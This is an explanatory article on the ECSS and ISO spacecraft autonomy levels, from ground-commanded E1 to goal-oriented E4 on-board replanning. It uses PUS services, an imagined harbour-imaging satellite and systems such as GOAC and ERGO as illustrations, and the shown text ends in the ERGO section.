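# The ECSS autonomy levels for spacecraft: execution, data and fault management

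## What are the ECSS autonomy levels, and where did they come from?

The ECSS autonomy levels grade how much a spacecraft does without its controllers on Earth. They are defined in a European engineering standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, the current version of which is ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025). One scale, E1 to E4, covers how operations are executed. At E1, controllers command the spacecraft in real time, and at E4 they send it a goal and the on-board software works out the commands. A second scale, D1 and D2, covers storing data on board. Earlier versions had a third scale, F1 and F2, for handling faults, but ECSS removed it in the October 2025 revision.

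ECSS defines on-board autonomy as a spacecraft's ability to manage "nominal or contingency operations" for a given period without intervention from the ground. Nominal operations are those that go to plan, and contingency operations are those that follow a failure. By this definition, a spacecraft that works through a list of stored commands for ten days without ground contact is autonomous for those ten days, even though people chose every command.

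### Spacecraft, ground and the link between them

Engineers divide a mission into a space segment and a ground segment. The space segment is the spacecraft and its payload, the instruments, cameras or transponders that are the reason for the flight. The ground segment, or simply the ground, is the people, stations and computer systems on Earth that prepare and run the operations. The ground sends telecommands by radio, each of them an instruction such as an order to switch on a heater. The spacecraft sends back telemetry, which includes scientific measurements and engineering telemetry, such as ongoing readings of voltages, temperatures and switch positions. Controllers can't inspect the spacecraft in person, so they know its condition mainly through telemetry.

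This link is neither permanent nor instantaneous, which limits how much of the controlling the ground can do itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Space Systems — Unmanned Spacecraft Operability* (2024), an unaltered reprint of the international standard ISO 14950, lists the reasons contact breaks off. Some are predictable, such as the orbit carrying the spacecraft out of a station's view or other missions needing their turn on the link. Others come without warning. The spacecraft can turn so that its antenna points away from Earth, its radio or a ground station can fail, or the signal can become too weak to use. Missions to other planets also lose contact around solar conjunction, when the Sun is close to the line between the spacecraft and Earth.

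A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so a controller sees a fault in the telemetry only after that delay, and the reply takes just as long to reach the spacecraft.

### How a space standard binds a project

ECSS, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, is a joint effort by the European Space Agency, national space agencies and European industry associations to develop common standards. It sets requirements for what a project must accomplish and lets the project decide how to organise the work. This standard covers the operability of uncrewed spacecraft, which is how well the ground can operate them throughout their lives, using resources economically and without endangering the spacecraft.

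The standard takes effect through contracts. A customer, often a space agency, issues a request for proposal, and companies bid. The customer's contract with the builder then names the standards the spacecraft has to meet. ECSS lists helping with such proposals as one of the document's purposes.

ECSS expects each mission to tailor the standard. Under the first issue, *Space segment operability* (2005), a project evaluates each requirement and selects those that will apply, modifying requirements or adding new ones only in exceptional cases. In the current version, adding mission-specific requirements is an ordinary part of tailoring. For twenty years, an annex helped projects select requirements by describing what might go wrong if a mission omitted each one, but ECSS removed it in 2025. ISO 14950 is stricter, requiring either the customer or the supplier to issue a matrix that marks every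 requirement as applicable or not and justifies each exclusion.

In the tailored text, the verb form determines whether a sentence binds the builder. ECSS uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permissions and "can" for possibilities. Sentences in the plain present or past tense state facts and impose no obligation. ECSS expects the project, during tailoring, to turn each recommendation into a requirement or delete it.

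### The eight levels

F1 and F2 belong only to the issues of 2005 and 2008. The other six levels are in force.

| Level | Scale | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Execution | The ground commands the spacecraft in real time; stored commands serve safety only. |
| E2 | Execution | The spacecraft carries out a plan of stored commands that the ground made in advance. |
| E3 | Execution | The spacecraft adapts its operations by reacting to on-board events and running stored procedures. |
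| E4 | Execution | The spacecraft replans its operations to meet a goal. |
| D1 | Data | The spacecraft stores essential data, such as event reports, after a ground outage or a failure. |
| D2 | Data | The spacecraft stores all mission data and does not depend on the ground being available. |
| F1 (2005 and 2008 only) | Faults | After a failure the spacecraft isolates the faulty part, reports it and goes into a safe state. |
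| F2 (2005 and 2008 only) | Faults | The spacecraft also restores normal operations and resumes its work. |

A mission has a position on each scale, so an engineer might describe a satellite as E2 and D2. The present version allows eight such combinations, down from sixteen in the older issues, which also had fault levels. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008) gives all three tables the title "Mission execution autonomy levels", including the ones for data and faults. This error was already there in 2005, and ECSS corrected the data table's title only in 2025.

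### The ISO levels of 2002 and 2004

Similar levels appeared earlier in *Space systems — Unmanned spacecraft operability* (2002), a draft by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The draft was open to a vote by ISO's national member bodies from January to June 2002. It had two scales, R1 to R5 for routine operations and C1 to C3 for contingency operations, and ISO noted that a spacecraft could be at a different level on each.

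ISO published the finished standard, *Space systems — Unmanned spacecraft operability* (2004), as ISO 14950 in February 2004. The levels hardly changed after the draft went to a vote. The tables in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint differ from the draft's only in spelling and in one "may" that became "can".

ECSS published its first issue about eighteen months later, on 5 August 2005, with three scales where ISO had two. The two standards share material. Both use nearly identical words to forbid a failure detection routine from repeating an alarm at every checking cycle while the same failure persists. Both also use the same infrared attitude sensor as their example of a unit that the ground sets up before switching it on. Some connection is therefore very likely, but whether ECSS took its levels from ISO is not established. Neither the foreword nor the list of normative references in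 the 2005 issue mentions ISO 14950, and an older common source would explain the overlap just as well.

The levels themselves correspond closely, with some telling differences.

| ISO 14950 | Nearest ECSS level | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| R1: real-time commanding for every reconfiguration | E1 | E1 also allows stored commands for safety. |
| R2: predictable operations from pre-programmed commands | E2 | R2 also covers stored procedures under ground control. |
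| R3: storage of mission products without loss | D2 | ECSS has storage on a scale of its own. |
| R4: event-driven control on board | E3 | E3 covers the execution of stored procedures in general. |
| R5: on-board planning to maximise mission products | E4 | E4 refers to goals in general. |
| C1: switch to survival mode, no attempt to continue | F1 | Little difference. |
| C2: switch to spare units to keep products coming | Between F1 and F2 | At C2 the ground analyses the problem and switches back to the main unit. |
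| C3: fully autonomous fault management | F2 | F2 names the result, which is resumed operations. |

ISO and ECSS classify stored procedures differently. These small programs, which ECSS calls on-board control procedures, can check telemetry and issue commands. ISO places the ability to load, start and stop them from the ground at R2, and doesn't require that an on-board event can start one until R4. ECSS lists their execution at E3 without distinguishing between ground and on-board triggers. A spacecraft that runs stored procedures only when a controller starts them therefore belongs at R2 under ISO and arguably at E3 under ECSS.

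The larger change was to give storage its own scale. ISO had made the ability to store "mission products", the data or services that a mission exists to deliver, the third of five levels, above executing stored commands and below reacting to events. The numbering suggests that each level includes those below it, but some ordinary spacecraft don't fit that pattern. A communications satellite that relays signals live may have nothing to store, yet it can react to on-board events in quite sophisticated ways, so it has R4's ability without R3's. An observation satellite with a large recorder has R3's ability without R2's if a controller at the console has to make every change of configuration. With separate scales, an engineer can accurately classify the first as E3 and D1 and the second as E1 and D2.

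Storage also differs in kind from execution. Moving up from E1 to E4 shifts the choice of commands from people to software, while a bigger recorder doesn't change who chooses them. Because the E scale leaves out storage, all its steps concern the same thing, which a reader cannot assume of R1 to R5.

ISO had some reason for its order, since a spacecraft that works for days out of contact needs somewhere to store its results. ECSS dealt with this in the 2008 issue by asking each mission to set three periods of autonomy, one for each scale: continuing operations, storing mission products, and staying safe after a single failure. The 2025 revision uses a single period for the first two, so the requirements again link working alone to storing the results, though the scales remain separate.

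The lower data level also has a counterpart in ISO 14950, in a requirement that isn't tied to any autonomy level. It obliges every mission with intermittent coverage to store whatever data the ground will need for monitoring and control, for the longest gap in coverage plus a margin.

### Reissue, European norm and revision

The second ECSS issue appeared on 31 July 2008. ECSS described the changes as editorial: a new template and new numbers for the requirements. (The letters jump from A to C because version B never came out.)

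In November 2014 CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the same text as a European norm, EN 16603-70-11, which was published in January 2015. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Space engineering* (2015), gives ECSS-E-ST-70-11C as the origin and mentions a mandate from the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association. National standards bodies in 33 countries had until July 2015 to adopt the norm and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but this requirement did not oblige any mission to reach a particular autonomy level.

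ECSS then did not revise the standard for seventeen years. Its draft revision, *Space segment operability* (2024), was open for public comment from 8 July to 20 September 2024, and the draft's list of tables no longer included the fault levels. ECSS cancelled the 2008 issue with the final Revision 1, dated 15 October 2025. Its stated reasons included the experience of modern operations, the needs of future missions and an overlap with its companion standard on the format of telecommand and telemetry packets.

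The ISO levels have changed less. ISO confirmed ISO 14950 in 2018 and lists the 2004 edition as current; a further periodic review closed in December 2023. ISO's *Space systems — Mission definition and execution of space activities* (2026), the draft ISO 23041, sets out what spacecraft owners must do throughout a mission. It reproduces ISO 14950 as an annex, with R1 to R5 and C1 to C3 word for word. According to its introduction, it cancels and replaces "ISO 14950:2023". ISO's catalogue has no edition of that year, so the date probably refers to the review. The draft cleared its enquiry stage on 28 May 2026 and can now go forward as a final draft.

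### What the levels oblige a builder to do

ISO 14950 prints a level's label beside individual requirements, and each labelled requirement is relevant only to spacecraft of that level. Eighteen requirements are marked R2, half of them about the on-board schedule of commands. Four are marked R3 and one is marked R4. R5 appears only together with C3, where the standard covers switching from one on-board processor to its spare. ISO 14950 does not state that higher levels include the lower ones, but the labels make sense only if they do. Otherwise, none of the schedule requirements would apply to a spacecraft at R4.

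The ECSS fault levels worked in much the same way. In the 2008 issue, F1 and F2 each had a numbered clause of "shall" requirements, and a further group, on recovery from failures, applied only to F2. A customer who wrote "F2" into a contract therefore invoked a specific set of obligations.

E1 to E4 and D1 and D2 have never been requirements, and no clause obliges a spacecraft to reach any particular level. Revision 1 gives every requirement its own identifying number, but the rows of the two level tables have none. ECSS introduces both tables by saying that the levels "can be identified", and under its own rules "can" marks descriptive text.

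The obligations are in the clauses around the tables. One requires the spacecraft to continue nominal operations without ground contact for a minimum number of days, which each mission specifies. Another requires that the ground be able to enable and disable each autonomous function individually. Neither clause refers to a level. The first is hard to reconcile with E1, where normal operations depend on real-time commands. An E1 mission would have to need no commands during that period, set the number very low, or remove the clause by tailoring.

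Many of the detailed requirements are also conditional, applying only if the function they cover exists on board. After the execution table, ECSS refers to three groups of these requirements, covering the on-board schedule, control procedures and event-action rules (which trigger a stored command when a defined event occurs). The schedule requirements detail E2, and the other two groups detail E3. ECSS gives no such reference for the replanning that defines E4, so a customer who wants an E4 spacecraft has to write the replanning requirements.

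## What does a spacecraft do on its own at levels E1, E2 and E3?

The operability standard describes each execution level in a line or two. The details are in a companion document, ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016), known as the packet utilization standard, or PUS. It defines optional on-board services, such as keeping a schedule of commands or checking a battery, and the messages through which the ground controls each one. In the 2025 operability standard, ECSS expects a spacecraft to provide its monitoring and control through PUS services and adds requirements for some of them. ECSS is revising PUS and opened a draft to public review in December 2024 (ECSS, 2024), but its *Active Standards* still listed the 2016 text in June 2026.

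Five PUS services supply most of the functions that define E1, E2 and E3.

| PUS service | Number | What sets it off | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based scheduling | 11 | The on-board clock reaches a set time. | E2; safety commands at E1 |
| Position-based scheduling | 22 | The spacecraft reaches a set point on its orbit. | E2; safety commands at E1 |
| On-board monitoring | 12 | A reading fails several checks in a row. | E3 |
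| Event-action | 19 | An on-board event occurs. | E3 |
| On-board control procedures | 18 | A command to start a procedure arrives, from the ground or from on board. | E3 |

### An example: photographing a harbour

The example for all three levels is an imaginary satellite with invented times and limits. It circles the Earth every 100 minutes and has to photograph a harbour at 10:05, which takes five commands. Its ground station can reach it from 09:00 to 09:10 and again from 10:40 to 10:50, so it crosses the harbour during a 90-minute gap in contact. Cloud may cover the harbour, or the battery may be below 40% charge, which is too low to run the camera safely.

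| Time | Command |
|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Switch the camera on |
| 10:03:00 | Turn the satellite towards the harbour |
| 10:05:00 | Start recording |
| 10:05:20 | Stop recording |
| 10:06:00 | Switch the camera off |

### E1: controllers send each command

At E1 the controllers send each command at the moment it should take effect, which they can do only while in contact with the satellite. They can't photograph the harbour using only their own station, so they have to hire a second one, near the harbour, that can reach the satellite from 10:00 to 10:10.

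Every command goes through the same cycle. The controller first checks that conditions on board are right for it. ECSS requires the housekeeping telemetry, the regular reports on the spacecraft's health, to show this unambiguously. The controller then sends the command, and the on-board software checks the packet. If the packet fails, for example because its length is wrong, the spacecraft rejects the command and sends the ground a failure report. Otherwise, it reports that it has accepted the command, then carries it out. The controller confirms the effect in the telemetry before sending the next command. Each command's maximum execution time must stay the same throughout the mission, so the controller knows how long to wait.

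For a satellite this close to Earth, the radio signal takes only a few milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from the people and computers on the ground. Suppose they need 30 seconds to read a value, decide and send a command. If the battery reading drops to 38% at 10:01, the controller leaves the camera off. If a new weather image shows cloud at 10:04, the controller cancels the recording. The controller can also handle situations nobody foresaw, as long as the link holds and 30 seconds is fast enough.

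If the spacecraft were orbiting Mars, a battery reading from 10:01 would reach Earth at 10:04 even with the shortest signal delay, and the reply would reach the spacecraft at about 10:07:30, after the flyover.

If the link drops at 10:04 with the camera on, the controllers can't switch the camera off. The stored commands that ECSS allows at E1 "for safety issues" can cover this case. Before switching the camera on, the controllers load a command that will switch it off at 10:08. If all goes well, the camera is already off by then and the stored command changes nothing. ECSS requires the spacecraft to acknowledge such a command as a success, not report it as an error.

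### E2: the spacecraft works through a schedule

At E2, controllers on the ground make the plan and the spacecraft carries it out alone, so the second station is unnecessary. During the 09:00 contact, the controllers load all five commands into the on-board schedule. Each entry is an ordinary command with a release time.

The scheduling service checks every entry as it arrives. Under PUS, it must reject an entry if the schedule is full, if the command inside fails the mission's checks, or if the release time isn't later than the current time by at least a margin that the mission sets. The service reports each rejection but accepts the valid entries from the same message, so the plan on board can be incomplete. If the service rejects only the command to turn the satellite, the camera will still switch on at 10:02 and photograph whatever is below. The controllers have until 09:10 to notice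 the failure report and send a corrected entry.

The schedule is off when the service starts, and the ground has to switch it on. Many missions will also want sub-schedules, an optional feature that keeps the commands for one operation together. Each new sub-schedule starts switched off, so the harbour commands can't run until the ground enables them as a set. Another option groups all the commands for one piece of equipment, such as the camera, so that the ground can switch off that group without affecting anything else.

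The ECSS operability standard also requires that the ground be able to load any telecommand into the schedule and edit the schedule while it runs. The schedule must be large enough to cover the whole period that the spacecraft has to work alone. A satellite that takes ten such pictures a day and works alone for ten days would need room for 500 entries.

At 10:02:00 the service releases the first command and deletes its entry. The camera's software handles the command as though the ground had just sent it, and addresses any report of success or failure to the ground. PUS therefore describes the schedule as "an extension of the ground monitoring and control". The satellite is out of contact, so the reports stay in on-board storage until 10:40.

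The service releases each command whether or not the previous one worked. If the camera fails to switch on at 10:02, the satellite still turns towards the harbour and the service still sends the command to start recording. To prevent this, the 2008 ECSS operability standard required an interlock that could make the release of later commands in the same sub-schedule depend on an earlier command. The 2025 scheduling requirements no longer include it.

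The satellite also keeps to the schedule when there is cloud or the battery is low. The controllers could last act on a forecast at 09:10, and if cloud has moved in since, the satellite still takes the picture. If the battery is at 38%, the camera still switches on unless the separate fault-handling functions intervene. The controllers can't find out about either problem until 10:40, 35 minutes after the flyover.

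#### Commands with the same release time

PUS does not specify the order in which the service releases two commands with the same release time. The ECSS operability standard requires the schedule to accept the command that arrives later and release it immediately after the one already loaded.

The order of loading can therefore affect the result. Suppose the controllers want a second picture to begin at 10:05:20, just as the first one ends. If they load "stop recording" before "start recording", the camera takes both pictures. If they load the commands in the reverse order, the start command reaches a camera that is already recording, the stop command then ends the recording, and the second picture is lost.

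#### Commands that the spacecraft never releases late

Suppose an on-board fault function switches the schedule off at 09:50, and the controllers switch it back on at 10:42, after all five release times in the harbour plan have passed. ECSS calls such commands "elapsed" and forbids the spacecraft to release them. In PUS, when a release time arrives, the service checks whether the entry is enabled, releases the command if it is, and deletes the entry in either case. By 10:42 the service has therefore deleted all five entries and can't release their commands late.

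ECSS gives no reason for the rule, but its other requirements suggest that the reason is that a command that is correct at one time can be harmful at another. ECSS requires that no telecommand executed at the wrong time can lead to the loss of the mission, and that a spacecraft detect and report failures such as the late execution of a scheduled command. If the schedule released the harbour commands at 10:42, the satellite would waste power by turning and imaging the wrong part of the Earth. A thruster firing released 40 minutes late could put the spacecraft into the wrong orbit.

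PUS doesn't require the service to notify the ground when it deletes a command without releasing it. If it doesn't, the controllers get no success or failure report and have to infer what happened by comparing the telemetry with their plan.

The service also applies the rule to each command separately. If the schedule comes back on at 10:04, the service has already deleted the commands to switch on the camera and turn the satellite. The command to start recording is not yet due, so the service releases it at 10:05:00 to a camera that is off. Controllers can prevent this by switching off the harbour sub-schedule before they restart the main schedule, but only if they are in contact with the satellite.

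#### From "time-tagged" to "deferred"

In 2008, ECSS described the stored commands at E1 as "time-tagged" and those at E2 as "time-based". In 2025, it replaced both terms with "deferred", which it defined as held in an on-board schedule "for release at a later time or position". ECSS accordingly changed the rule on equal release times to refer to a release "tag".

The new wording covers the position-based service in PUS, which tags each command with an orbit number and an angle along that orbit, measured from the point where the spacecraft crosses the equator. Position tags help when the predicted timing is slightly wrong. If the satellite runs three seconds late, a recording set for 10:05:00 starts about 20 kilometres short of the intended place. With a position tag, the recording starts in the right place, as long as the spacecraft's estimate of its own position is accurate.

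A mission that schedules by time can use another optional PUS feature, which moves a set of release times earlier or later with one instruction. This works only while ground controllers are in contact with the spacecraft and know about the error.

Position-based entries can also repeat. A command to switch on the transmitter before each pass over a polar station can stay in the schedule and go out every orbit or every few orbits. If a repeating entry is disabled when it is due, the service moves it to its next due orbit instead of deleting it. The service still doesn't send the missed command late, but the operation resumes on a later orbit.

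Under the 2025 definition, every deferred command is in an on-board schedule, so an E1 spacecraft with stored safety commands must have a schedule, just as an E2 spacecraft does. The difference is therefore that an E1 mission uses the schedule only for protection, while an E2 mission also uses it for normal operations.

### E3: the spacecraft reacts to events

An E3 spacecraft can still follow a schedule, and it can change what it does according to conditions on board. In PUS this begins with the monitoring service, which compares readings with limits set by ground controllers. It can check that a value lies within a range or that a switch is in the expected position. An optional check covers how fast a value is changing. Ground controllers can also attach a condition to a check, for example to ignore the camera's temperature readings while the camera is off.

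For the harbour satellite, the controllers set a lower limit of 40% on the battery charge, to be checked every ten seconds. They require three low readings in a row so that one faulty reading can't cancel the picture. If the charge is low at 10:01:00, 10:01:10 and 10:01:20, the status changes to "below low limit" at the third reading, and the service raises an event. The service raises events only when the status changes, so it raises no more while the charge stays low.

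The event-action service then looks for a matching rule. Each rule pairs one event with one command, which the service releases immediately. The command can reconfigure equipment directly, or it can start a control procedure or a stored sequence of commands. Here the ground has stored a command to switch off the harbour sub-schedule. The service releases it at 10:01:20, 40 seconds before the camera would have come on. The schedule deletes the five camera commands at their release times without releasing them. At 10:40 the controllers read the event report and learn why they have no picture.

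Within one event-action service, an event can have only one action, and a new rule is off until the ground enables it. The ground must switch a rule off before changing its action. A rule stays on after it fires, so it fires again at the next matching event. ECSS attributes the command a rule releases to whoever loaded the rule, normally the ground, as it does for a scheduled command.

ECSS has relaxed its reporting requirements for these actions since 2008, when every triggered action had to produce its own event report. The 2025 event-action requirements do not include that rule, but ECSS now requires the housekeeping telemetry to include every autonomous action "of operational significance", meaning one that changes the on-board configuration or requires intervention from the ground.

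A rule that releases a fixed command can easily do the wrong thing. Suppose the battery becomes low at 10:04:00, when the camera is already on. The event comes at 10:04:20, and the rule switches off the harbour sub-schedule as before. But the sub-schedule also contains the command to switch the camera off at 10:06:00, so the camera stays on and keeps draining the battery. To avoid this, the spacecraft has to check whether the camera is on before it acts, which a single stored command can't do.

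### Control procedures

An on-board control procedure, or OBCP, can make such a check because it can read telemetry and choose between branches before it sends a command. ECSS takes the idea of a step, the smallest operational unit within a procedure, from its separate 2010 standard for OBCPs. The ground can send the procedure's code in a message or command the spacecraft to load it from a file already on board. A separate command must then activate the procedure, unless the ground uses an optional command that both loads and activates it.

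A procedure can take values, called arguments, when it starts. One imaging procedure could serve every site if the ground supplied the coordinates and the maximum acceptable cloud cover each time. PUS leaves it to the procedure to check these values. If a controller enters a cloud limit of 500% by mistake, the satellite will accept it unless the programmer included a check.

To deal with cloud, the harbour satellite needs a way to detect it, such as a forward-looking sensor whose software estimates the cloud cover. ECSS requires procedures to have access to every engineering telemetry parameter that the ground can see, so the mission would publish the estimate as one of these. The schedule still switches the camera on and turns the satellite, but at 10:04:30 it starts a procedure in place of the remaining commands:

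1. Read the estimate of cloud cover over the harbour.
2. If it is below 50%, record the harbour from 10:05:00 to 10:05:20.
3. Otherwise, turn towards a backup site that the ground has chosen and record it from 10:06:30 to 10:06:50.
4. Switch the camera off.

The satellite decides between the two sites 35 minutes before the controllers could have intervened, but they chose both sites and the 50% limit.

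ECSS requires that procedures and event-action rules be able to send any command that the ground can send. A procedure could therefore fire the thrusters if its programmer included the command, so the decisions a satellite makes on its own when it moves from E2 to E3 aren't limited to minor matters such as the camera.

The ground can suspend a procedure and resume it later, or end it with either a "stop", which takes effect at the end of the current step, or an "abort", which takes effect at once. An abort can, for example, leave a camera on with no remaining instruction to switch it off. A programmer can reduce this risk by dividing the procedure into steps that each end in a safe configuration, so that the ground can use "stop" instead.

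The reporting level determines how much the controllers learn afterwards. PUS offers four levels: no progress reports; reports when the procedure starts, pauses or ends; reports at each step; and detailed reports that can include each branch taken. At the detailed level, the controllers can see at 10:40 that the satellite chose the backup site because of the cloud estimate. With no progress reports, they have to work this out from other telemetry.

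Reports on a command released by a schedule or an event-action rule go to the ground as the command's original source, but when a procedure sends the command, PUS directs the reports to the on-board software that runs procedures. The ECSS operability standard still requires an anomaly report to the ground whenever a command generated on board fails. A success need not produce a separate report to the ground.

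ECSS defines an on-board procedure as one "whose activation is under ground segment control", but at E3 an event can start a procedure while the satellite is out of contact. This fits the definition if control includes writing the rule in advance and being able to switch it off, but not if a person must approve each start.

### Known responses, unforeseen combinations

People write all of an E3 spacecraft's rules and procedures beforehand, so an engineer can list everything it might do in response to an event, which isn't possible for an E4 spacecraft. PUS offers an optional report of all the event-action rules currently on board. If an event has no rule, the spacecraft reports it but takes no action through the event-action service. For example, a satellite whose sensor detects only cloud will still photograph a harbour covered by smoke.

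A list of the responses doesn't show how they will combine. ECSS requires a spacecraft to be able to run more than one procedure at once, and two sensible procedures can undo each other's work. Suppose the controllers replace the faulty battery rule with one that starts a power-saving procedure, which switches off the harbour sub-schedule and then the camera. Suppose also that, as a precaution, the programmer of the cloud procedure has made it switch the camera on before recording if it is off.

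At 10:04:30 the cloud procedure starts, finds too much cloud and begins turning the satellite towards the backup site. At 10:04:40 the monitoring service raises a low-battery event. The power-saving procedure switches the camera off and ends. Shortly before 10:06:30 the cloud procedure finds the camera off and switches it back on, with the battery still low. The battery rule doesn't fire again, because the battery's status hasn't changed since the first event.

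ECSS requires that missions be able to give some procedures, such as those that handle faults, priority over others. Priority determines which procedure goes first when two conflict, but it may not help here, since the power-saving procedure has finished by the time the cloud procedure switches the camera on. A more reliable solution is for the power-saving procedure to abort the cloud procedure before doing anything else, which it can do because the abort command is one of those available to the ground.

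In 2008, ECSS required mechanisms to avoid or recover from conflicts between autonomous actions and scheduled commands. The 2025 revision extends the requirement to conflicts between several autonomous actions, but leaves the choice of mechanism to the mission. PUS doesn't provide a general safeguard either, because ECSS makes each mission responsible for protection against "inadequate operations". Checking combinations of rules can be a large task, since ten rules make 45 pairs and, if each rule fires once, can fire in 3,628,800 different orders.

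## What does goal-oriented operation at level E4 require, and who has flown it?

At E4, ground control sends a goal, such as photographing a harbour, and onboard software works out which commands will achieve it and when to release them. When conditions change, the software works out a new sequence, possibly one that nobody on Earth has seen. At E3, by contrast, people write every response in advance, even if the spacecraft chooses between them while out of contact.

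ECSS gives this ability a single line, "Goal-oriented mission re-planning", so the detail has to come from systems that engineers have built. Their algorithms differ, but they broadly share a loop of five parts:

1. A goal states the desired result, often with a priority or a deadline.
2. A model describes the actions open to the spacecraft, including what each one requires, how long it takes and what it uses up.
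3. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal within the limits on power, time, memory and pointing.
4. An executive turns the planned actions into commands and releases them.
5. A monitor compares the telemetry with the plan's predictions. If they differ too much, the planner runs again from the new state.

### Two pictures and one battery

Suppose that at 09:00 the controllers of the imaginary harbour satellite send it two goals instead of five commands. One goal, worth 10 points, is to photograph the harbour at 10:05, and the other, worth 6 points, is to photograph a dam at 10:15. The battery charge must not fall below 40%. As before, the satellite is out of contact from 09:10 to 10:40.

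The model predicts a charge of 52% at 10:00. Aiming the camera turns the solar panels away from the Sun, so taking the harbour picture lowers the charge by 8 percentage points and taking the dam picture lowers it by 7. If the charge otherwise stays level, the planner has four options.

| Plan | Points | Charge left | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | 0 | 52% | Yes |
| Harbour only | 10 | 44% | Yes |
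| Dam only | 6 | 45% | Yes |
| Both | 16 | 37% | No |

The planner chooses the harbour and then works out the steps. In the model, the camera can record only if it is on and pointing at the site, and it must be off when not in use. The planner therefore adds commands to switch the camera on and turn the satellite before the recording, and to switch the camera off afterwards. The resulting plan has the same five commands that the controllers wrote themselves at E2.

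At 10:01 the monitor finds the charge at 56%, because the heaters have used less power than predicted. The planner runs again and adds the picture of the dam, because taking both pictures would now leave the charge at 41%.

At 10:04 the satellite's forward-looking sensor detects thick cloud over the harbour. By then the satellite has turned and switched on its camera, using 3 percentage points of charge and leaving 53%. The planner then drops the harbour and keeps the dam, which will leave 46%. It also switches the camera off until shortly before the dam. This avoids the problem with the E3 battery rule, but only because the planner's model includes the camera's state.

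A programmer could write an E3 procedure for this case, since two goals give only four possible selections. Twenty goals give 1,048,576, not counting differences in the order or timing of the activities. Nobody can write a branch for each, so the software has to search.

The border between E3 and E4 is less clear for some real systems. *Proactive-reactive on-board planning for complete goal-oriented automation* (Maderna and Giordana, 2023) describes two of them. VAMOS, from the German Aerospace Center, reacts to events by choosing between timelines that the ground has calculated in advance, which makes it E3 by the ECSS definitions. MEXEC, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), receives each goal as a network of tasks and schedules them without conflicts. It is closer to E4, although people have already done part of the work of breaking the goal down. ECSS doesn't define "goal", so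 it has no rule for how much of that work the spacecraft must do.

### How a planner searches

Maderna and Giordana work for AIKO, an Italian company that develops its own on-board planner. The planner starts with an incomplete plan that contains the known facts, such as the satellite's current state and the times of its ground contacts. It then looks for flaws, such as overlapping activities or a battery that runs too low. It usually starts with the flaw that has the fewest possible fixes, because this reveals dead ends early. If a fix leads to a contradiction, the planner returns to its last choice and tries another option.

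The planner treats an optional picture as a flaw, which it can fix by including the picture or leaving it out. With the charge at 52%, the planner might include both the harbour and the dam and then find a new flaw, because the battery falls to 37%. It could fix that by shortening an activity, moving one, or adding time to recharge. If ten minutes between the pictures isn't enough to recharge and neither picture can move, the planner goes back and leaves out the dam.

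Maderna and Giordana check resource limits against the worst case, since the planner can't predict exactly how long every activity will take. This protects the battery, but it can rule out a picture the satellite could have taken. Replanning with the actual charge recovers some of these pictures.

The finished plan contains ranges of times instead of fixed ones. For example, the turn towards the harbour might start at any time between 10:02:30 and 10:03:30, and the executive chooses when. A short delay therefore doesn't force the planner to start again. In simulated Earth observation missions, Maderna and Giordana found that this approach performed better than traditional control from the ground. A simulation leaves out any difference between the model and a real satellite, which is one reason hardware tests matter so much at E4.

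### Which systems have reached hardware or space

Engineers have tested E4 systems in laboratories, in a desert and in space, but few have gone into routine use. Most of their developers don't use the ECSS scale, so assigning a level often means comparing the system with the ECSS definition.

| System | Furthest stage | Basis for the E4 grade |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent (NASA) | Experiment in space | ECSS definition, in hindsight |
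| Earth Observing-1 software (NASA) | Routine use in orbit | ECSS definition, in hindsight |
| GOAC (ESA) | Prototype on the ground | ECSS definition |
| ERGO (European Union) | Field test in Morocco | The developers' own grading |
| OPS-SAT experiment (ESA) | Experiment in orbit | ECSS definition |
| orbital_OLIVER (AIKO) | Experiments in orbit with parts of the system | ECSS definition |

### GOAC: a rover that plans its own pictures

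ESA funded the Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller (GOAC) from September 2009 to October 2011, according to *GOAC*, the project page of ISTC-CNR, the Italian institute that supplied the planner. The Spanish company GMV led the project. GOAC's lower layer operates the robot's equipment and reacts quickly to failures, while its upper layer makes long-term plans. *Autonomous Controller for Space Robotic Systems Based on High Level Goals* (Ceballos, 2012) sums up the operators' role as telling the system "what to do instead of how to do it".

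*Using Validation and Verification Techniques for Robust Plan Execution*, by Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta, describes a test problem from the project. A rover has a camera on a mount that can turn and tilt, and its goal is to take a list of pictures, each with a specified location and camera angle. The mount must be in its safe position while the rover drives. The rover must stand still to take or transmit a picture, and it can transmit only while an orbiter is in view.

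For each picture, the planner has to work out the whole chain of activities: driving to the place, aiming the camera, taking the picture, transmitting it when the orbiter next appears, returning the mount to its safe position and moving on.

The rover can't control when the orbiter appears, and a plan that works with one set of timings may fail with another. Orlandini and colleagues therefore used a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible behaviours mathematically. They treated the plan as a game between the rover and its surroundings. If the rover has a winning strategy, the program turns it into a controller that achieves the goals under any timings the model allows. If the rover has no winning strategy, the program produces an example of how the plan can fail. They judged the extra computing time acceptable for a planner that looks only a short way ahead. The guarantee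 covers only what is in the model, so a wheel that slips in a way nobody modelled could still make the plan fail.

GOAC produced a prototype. ESA then funded a successor, GOTCHA, and tested it on a rover at one of ESA's sites. ESA's *Autonomous software makes planning easy* gives "do survey X" as its example of a goal. GOTCHA can change its plan to fit in a new goal or to deal with an error during execution.

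### ERGO: results from the desert

The European Robotic Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller (ERGO) has the most detailed published results of these European systems. GMV developed it with Airbus, several universities and other partners, using European Union funding.

In *The ERGO framework and its use in planetary/orbital scenarios*, Ocón, Colmenero and colleagues (2018) use E1 to E4 as settings that controllers can change by telecommand. The same rover can work at E1 during maintenance and at E4 on an ordinary day. The software also lowers the level by itself if equipment fails or the planner can't find a plan. An "E4 rover" in this sense can run at E4 but may spend much of its time at a lower level.

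ERGO receives commands in files and processes either every command in a file or none. This avoids the partly accepted plans possible at E2.

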